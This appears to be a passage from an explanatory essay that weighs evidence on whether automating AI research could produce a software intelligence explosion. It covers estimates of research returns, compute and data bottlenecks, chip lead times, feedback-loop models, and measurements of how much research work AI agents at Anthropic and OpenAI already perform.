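The method gives a low *r* for the whole US economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used data from Bloom and colleagues for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so *r* is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate was about 0.32, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1. If AI software behaved like this, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and the loop would fizzle out almost at once.

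Computer chips are very different, with an *r* of about 5, because their density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for the price of computing power, about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these figures may be too high, because chips also got cheaper through practice and large-scale production.

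All these estimates depend on counting the right researchers. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and they couldn't construct a single measure of the research behind them. They reported the cases they were most confident in, which may not be typical.

Erdil and colleagues also found a statistical problem in the data for the US economy. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The ratio *r* is much better determined, at about 0.25, but only if one assumes that research effort matters at all. The data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the researchers Bloom and colleagues counted had no effect on productivity, though few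 people believe that. This uncertainty weakens both the case that ideas are getting harder to find across the economy and any confident use of the same method to predict an explosion.

### Estimates for software

For software, most central estimates of *r* are above 1. Eth and Davidson collected the following figures, mainly from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
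|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant case, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as current AI. Its 90 per cent range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. The measure of research effort was the number of authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, and the range doesn't account for the chance that this was the wrong group to count. The choice matters a great deal in a young field, because a narrow group of specialists starts small and grows quickly, which makes *r* look low, while a broader group grows more slowly, which makes *r* look high.

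The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson say it deserves "an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards, since the figures mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better surrounding software. Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were worth about as much each year as better training algorithms, so including them would roughly double *r*. The figures also leave out new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, and Eth and Davidson think including these might double *r* again. Their best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4.

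The adjustments are reasonable in direction, but nobody has measured their size, and they are much of the reason the whole range lies above 1. The historical figures also come from decades in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better chips. Others who use the same evidence are more cautious. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a default *r* of 1.25 but allows about a tenfold uncertainty in the parameter for ideas getting harder to find, so *r* could be well above or well below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the evidence for an *r* above 1 suggestive but the data behind it weak.

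Even a perfect estimate would describe only human researchers, and AI researchers may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication, since copies of a system can share databases, whereas people can't share memories. A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests otherwise. In it, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run.

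The agents' results came from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed. But the experiment shows why λ could be much lower for AI than for people. Ten thousand copies of one model may all find the same easy improvements and miss the same hard ones. Adding more copies would then increase the workforce in the equation without adding much research, until someone built a better model.

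### How far an explosion could go

An *r* above 1 can't last forever. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. As software approaches that limit, *r* falls to zero, and growth starts slowing as soon as *r* drops below 1. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how much the software can still improve when AI takes over the research.

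Eth and Davidson compare AI with the brain to argue that AI could learn much more efficiently. The brain is commonly estimated to perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up to be a productive adult takes around 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶, about a hundred times as many, and the first systems to automate AI research will probably use far more. Just matching a person's learning efficiency would therefore be an improvement of several orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that more efficient learning is physically possible, but not that researchers would find improvements fast enough to keep *r* above 1.

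Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, ran simulations with a range of values for such unknowns. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into that time. By these estimates, a substantial burst of progress is more likely than not, but the extreme growth in the lower rows of the table for *r* is unlikely.

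They estimated how far software is from its limits by asking people in interviews how efficiency might improve beyond the level of the brain and to guess how large the gains would be. In a later discussion, one of them accepted that the uncertainty was far greater than the simulations had allowed for, and that a wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

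### Testing the loop on current AI

All these estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself while people still did much of the work. Their condition has three parts, which multiply together:

returns to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

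They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

As before, *r* is the returns to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assume research effort has too, which makes *r* equal to 1. That is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range because it includes none of their upward adjustments. The gain in capability from better algorithms is about 6.5, so 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index and a doubling adds about 4.5. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself.

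One estimate of how close AI is to this threshold compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to roughly 9 per cent per point, compounded.

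Multiplying 1, 0.09 and 6.5 gives about 0.6, which means that when algorithms became 10 per cent more efficient, the resulting AI raised research effort by only about 6 per cent. Without more people or chips, research effort would have had to rise by 10 per cent to keep the pace of progress constant. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

The inputs to this calculation vary greatly in quality.

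| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | Measured, but in a 2024 study of the first stage of training. Estimates for all of training are 3.5 and 10 times a year |
| Growth in research effort | 3 times a year | Partly guessed. Outsiders have estimated growth in staff and chips, but not how companies divide their research spending |
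| Gain in capability from better algorithms | 6.5 | Inferred from the effect of more computing power, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect |
| Gain in research effort per index point | 9% | A rough calculation from staff's own estimates of their productivity |

Small changes to these inputs can reverse the result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and everything else stays the same, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But if AI has only doubled staff productivity, each point was worth about 4.4 per cent, below both thresholds.

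Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 per cent figure is too high for the period it describes. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Research also needs computing power, so making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. The fourfold figure also comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the 16-point gap.

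The figure is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points were worth 5 per cent each, the last eight would have to be worth about 13 per cent each to give the same fourfold total. The loop could therefore be much closer to the threshold now than the average suggests, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

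Their paper also includes a check that doesn't depend on what staff say about themselves. Earlier research on the trade-off between better models and more computing time implies that one index point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. How much this raises research effort as a whole depends on how important AI researchers are among its inputs, which can be measured by the share of research spending that goes on running AI, if companies spend their money efficiently. For research effort to rise by 15 per cent per point, that share would have to be about half if a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more AI researchers, and practically all of it if the figure is 15 per cent.

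No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the company did not give the current figure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become when models are more capable. The result would replace the least well-supported number in the calculation.

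## Limits set by computing power, data and waiting time

An AI researcher with an idea for training models better usually has to train some models to test it, and those experiments need chips. The simplest version of the software model leaves out the experiments and includes only the computing power needed to run the researchers. If all the chips are busy, adding a million researchers may achieve little, because their experiments would have to wait.

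### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A city can make up for a shortage of buses with more trams, which are substitutes, but not with more bus drivers, which are complements.

Suppose an AI company gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips, and that researchers and chips initially each provide half of its research effort. If they are perfect substitutes, effort goes from 0.5 + 0.5 to 5 + 0.5, a 5.5-fold increase. If they are perfect complements, every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, so the new researchers have no chips to use and effort stays at 1.

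Most real cases fall in between. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table applies their standard formula to the same company.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 320,000 | None |
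| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ modestly for a tenfold increase and enormously for a millionfold one. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise, but the ceiling may be high. The row for σ = 0.83 matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent indefinite acceleration but still allow a very large burst of progress first.

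Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects the condition for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* times labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if they did, a fixed staff of human researchers would also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

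Even the middle case requires a high *r*. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that leading companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. That leaves a third for labour, so *r* would have to be above 3. Multiplying *r* by a third puts all of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below 1, and would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.33 to 1.33.

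### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to use more than 1 per cent more compute per employee, σ is above 1. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, pay from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from chip rental prices.

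Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they used raw computing power as the input, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best current model, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

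The answers differ because computation got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but a frontier model needs ten times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the same period. In the first version, which uses the price of a calculation, they were switching to a cheaper input. In the second, which uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, they were paying more for an input they couldn't do without.

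One reason to prefer the second version, as Whitfill and Wu point out, is that adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the data behind this version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs, which would make research compute about nine times training compute rather than a third of it.

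Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the actual ratio had stayed the same for a decade. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

Better statistics on the same 27 observations won't settle this, so Ho and Whitfill want direct experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such as replacing the human teams with AI agents, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill concede that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier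 training run, which few organisations have.

### Getting more out of each experiment

In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's article *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that the ratio of researchers to computing power in AI has already changed by several orders of magnitude. The reader argued that if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck along the way, and neither did. Tom Davidson, who wrote the article, found this objection compelling against the simple formula and moved towards a σ above 0.83. He thought it less powerful if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, presumably because the number of those per researcher has changed much less.

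Researchers can also learn from experiments far smaller than frontier training runs. If results from runs a thousandth of the size reliably hold at full scale, researchers can use the compute for one full-sized experiment to run a thousand small ones instead. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up research without changing whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To change that, AI would have to keep increasing its lead over people in predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

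A larger research workforce could also choose experiments more carefully, thinking through each idea and discarding the weak ones before using any chips. How much this would help depends on how much anyone can know about a training method without trying it.

Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get progressively faster on the same hardware. If efficiency doubles, a company that could train last year's best model ten times can now train it twenty times. But it will probably also use the better algorithms to train a more capable model on all the compute it has. If its experiments have to be as large as that new model's training run, the company can still run only ten. Their argument is therefore strongest for research that doesn't need experiments on that scale.

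### Algorithms that need scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress in algorithms depended on growing compute. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues reverted components of a small modern network to older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the components together made the network 7.9 times as efficient as a typical design from before 2017, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

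Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, a 2017 design that can process a whole passage in parallel. They tested both at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. A later correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. The researchers could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

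Part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be the same few inventions producing larger gains as compute grows, and this kind of progress would stop if compute stopped growing. In one example, a series of ever larger models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with ordinary Transformers.

It would also lower the estimates of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues assumed threefold progress a year in their calculation, but they report Gundlach's rates as about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, *r* falls from 1 to 0.83 at the frontier rate and to 0.37 at the small-scale rate.

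A company whose supply of chips stopped growing could still train models at the scale it had reached, however, and an invention as good as the Transformer would bring its full benefit at that scale. Such an invention would be hard to find, because some methods look unremarkable or even harmful in small models and help only in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviewed past advances and found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important ones.

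Gundlach's largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations that are sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. The analysis also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scale but explain it differently. Companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

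### Data

If Beren Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, automated researchers would need better data as well as chips. Some of the progress in data comes from filtering out poor text, and developers can't gain as much by doing that again. New text is also limited, and the online essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that developers will run out of natural text around the end of the decade.

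Gundlach's review of other studies gives less weight to data, at least for the first stage of training. Most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though one newer collection was reportedly ten times as good. Ho and colleagues argued that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

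Practice tasks for the later stages of training should be easier to produce in larger numbers, at least where a computer can check the answers. For other tasks, new knowledge may have to come from outside the data centre. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares current models with students, who learn mostly from textbooks, whereas scientists also have to make new observations. If models need laboratory experiments to improve further, they will improve only as fast as someone can run those experiments.

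### Waiting for results and for chips

Some research steps have to happen in order, whatever the budget. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. If each advance builds on the result of a two-month training run, at most six runs fit into a year. Efficiency gains can shorten the runs, but only if developers don't use the gains to train larger models. The standard equation has no such limit, so Ho and Whitfill think it may greatly overstate how fast automated research would go.

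Hardware improvements take longer, because a factory has to produce the new chips and a data centre has to install them before anyone can use a better design. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long companies have to wait at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | About 0.5 |
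| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because they want to see what each step earns before they fund the next. The longer each step takes, the longer they wait for that evidence. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

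Companies can build data centres faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI finished one for more than 100,000 chips in 122 days. The world's AI computing capacity has so far also grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to the 2026 figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Slower growth in compute would matter even without an intelligence explosion. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of compute for training and experiments. On that assumption, if compute grew at half its current exponential rate, each doubling of the time horizon would take twice as long. Companies could delay this slowdown for a while by moving compute from experiments to final training runs, but they would then run fewer experiments to find better algorithms.

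### Better chips, more chips and more money

All of this assumes that AI improves only software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add two other feedback loops. AI could design better chips and take over more of the work of producing them. These loops matter a great deal if researchers and chips are complements, because ten times the researchers with ten times the compute gives ten times the research effort, whatever σ is. They are slower than the software loop, since each turn requires factories to make new chips.

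*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which such loops together produce explosive growth, meaning growth faster than exponential. It treats the economy as a network in which progress in one field can speed up research in others.

Suppose, for example, that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.7 per cent, and that chips have the same effect on chip progress. Each loop on its own is below the threshold of 1, so progress would slow down. Now suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either field also speeds up progress in the other by 0.4 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent. This is more than the 1 per cent improvement in the technologies, so growth accelerates. If the cross-effects were only 0.2 per cent, the total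 would be 0.9 and progress would slow down. Progress would also slow down if software helped chips but chips did nothing for software, because there would be no loop between them.

For larger networks, where the effects are all different, the same test uses the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects. This number measures how strongly the whole network amplifies progress once the fields have settled into a stable proportion to one another. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue exceeds 1.

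The network also includes an economic loop. More capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. This loop can offset diminishing returns even where the technological loops are too weak to do so alone. Unlike the software loop, it depends on deployment, because a model has to be used to earn money.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. It produced a singularity within six years of software research being fully automated, with 5 per cent automation in other fields. They also found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. By Ord's theorem, however, an actual singularity would also need ever shorter feedback loops, but a new chip factory takes four or five years to build.

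Other models treat hardware more simply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies how fast AI has to take over tasks that only people can do, but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future research.

A single company can already complete the economic loop by selling a better model and buying more chips with the revenue, without visibly affecting the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the strength of the software loop at about 0.6, so the other loops would have to supply about 0.4 to reach the threshold. They treat extra training compute as equivalent to better algorithms. On that assumption, and counting only the chips used for training, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise the company's budget for new chips by about 6 per cent.

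Leading companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, but some of that growth comes from customers who are only now starting to use abilities that models already had. Investors also still provide most of the money these companies spend. The important quantity is how much each further gain in capability adds to the budget, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

### Whether the economy is large enough

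Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the network model, has also argued that AI companies could "run out of GDP". In his forthcoming paper, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, he argues that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. If spending on AI compute started at 1 per cent of world output and grew 2.2-fold a year, while the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would equal the whole of world output in about six years, so spending growth would have to slow long before then.

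If spending levelled off, computing power could keep growing as chips got cheaper, but much more slowly. At the pace of Moore's law, about 32-fold in ten years, a constant budget buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, whereas capacity is currently growing 3.3-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that it would then take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in training compute.

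Halperin's two arguments are compatible, and both depend on how much AI adds to output. If AI raises output quickly, the economy grows along with the cost of the chips, and the loop can continue. If it doesn't, AI research must find improvements that need little extra compute before spending reaches its limit. AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with what the models can do, which for now favours the pessimistic case. That could change quickly if companies learned to use the models they already have.

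## How much of AI research is already automated

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and help with nearly every stage of their research. Their share of the research is harder to estimate because they are much better at some parts of it than others. One part is execution, which means carrying out a task that someone has already specified, such as writing a training program or running an experiment. Another is judgement about what to try, which includes choosing the next experiment, deciding whether to trust a result and knowing when to abandon an approach. The third is direction-setting, which means choosing which problems to work on. Most published figures measure execution, and most come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models they are measuring.

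### Code and agent hours

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published that June. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

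Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have given an engineer four years for the job, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

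Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of the job. Suppose a project takes ten hours, four of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project now takes six and a half hours, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as productive. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck of this kind.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to the eightfold figure. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The real increase was much larger, so either code is partly replacing other work, for example when engineers build something to find out whether it works instead of thinking it through, or much of the extra code is worth little. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reader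 replied that AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, added up over all the agents running at once. The measure counts running time regardless of what the agent achieves, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent fixing a serious fault.

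Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day in August, at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report that November, put the figure at $2,400, but research output probably didn't also quadruple in those few months. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but its supply of chips had also grown significantly.

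Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be getting this help from agents instead, which saves time for both them and the teams that ran the office hours.

### Tasks with a clear goal

Success rates are more informative than usage. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

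These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure AI's share of the research. Researchers presumably delegate what they expect an agent to manage, which raises the success rate, but they also delegate harder work as the models improve, which lowers it. In OpenAI's September data, another AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

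OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Anthropic's success rates are higher. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though the judge was also a Claude model. In Anthropic's example of such a task, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. With very little guidance, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Claude had to find its own method, but the goal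 was clear because everyone could agree on whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

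The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns that they don't carry over to real training runs. The comparison with a person also covers only one working day, which matters because agents' early gains tend to level off, as they did in METR's NanoGPT experiment.

### Why gains from agents run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

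share of apples remaining = *h* × e^(−(*H* + *R*)) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*H*)

*H* and *R* are the amounts of picking that people and robots have done, each adjusted for speed. *R* appears only in the term for the low apples, so no amount of picking by robots can reduce what remains on the high branches.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and an agent can find 40 of them. Each week the agent finds half of what remains of those 40, while a person finds 5 per cent of all the improvements that remain. The table shows how many improvements each would find working alone.

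| Weeks of work | One agent | Two agents | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 38 | 10 |
| 5 | 39 | 40 | 23 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 26 | 40 | 40 | 74 |

The person catches up after ten weeks, so on this program the agent is worth about ten weeks of human work. A second agent finds 40 improvements sooner but never finds another. For real agents in March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate the figure at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

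In the usual models of automated research, a better AI system permanently speeds up progress. In Cunningham and Shetty's orchard model, each new AI system produces a single jump, after which progress returns to the human rate until a more capable system arrives. They still expect the overall trend to look smooth, because companies release new systems often and human discoveries open up new easy improvements for agents to find.

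Their examples fit the model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but that they were not groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people invented a training method, Muon, that cut the time by 21 per cent. Developers of several large models have since adopted it. Two of the contributions from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent.

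Agents have become more capable since then. Their result on Anthropic's test rose from 3 to 52 in less than a year, and by August 2026 they had reportedly beaten a human baseline in a version of the same public contest. In mathematics, the October results show that a new model can suddenly solve many problems that earlier ones could not. Cunningham and Shetty's model is consistent with such jumps. It implies that the value of the next AI model depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just too hard for the current one to find, which nobody knows.

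### Choosing what to try

Agents can choose their own experiments successfully when they have a score to aim for. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

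People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic calls this open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) group it with tasks that a computer can check, because the agents could always see whether an idea had raised the score. The agents' methods also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and noticing such problems early is part of good research judgement.

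Anthropic tested judgement more directly with records of real research sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

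Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If that rate also applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would win about 42 per cent of comparisons across both sets. The rate in real sessions could be lower, since they may contain more good moves than bad ones. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent on the first set is better evidence, because the choice of moments affected both models alike.

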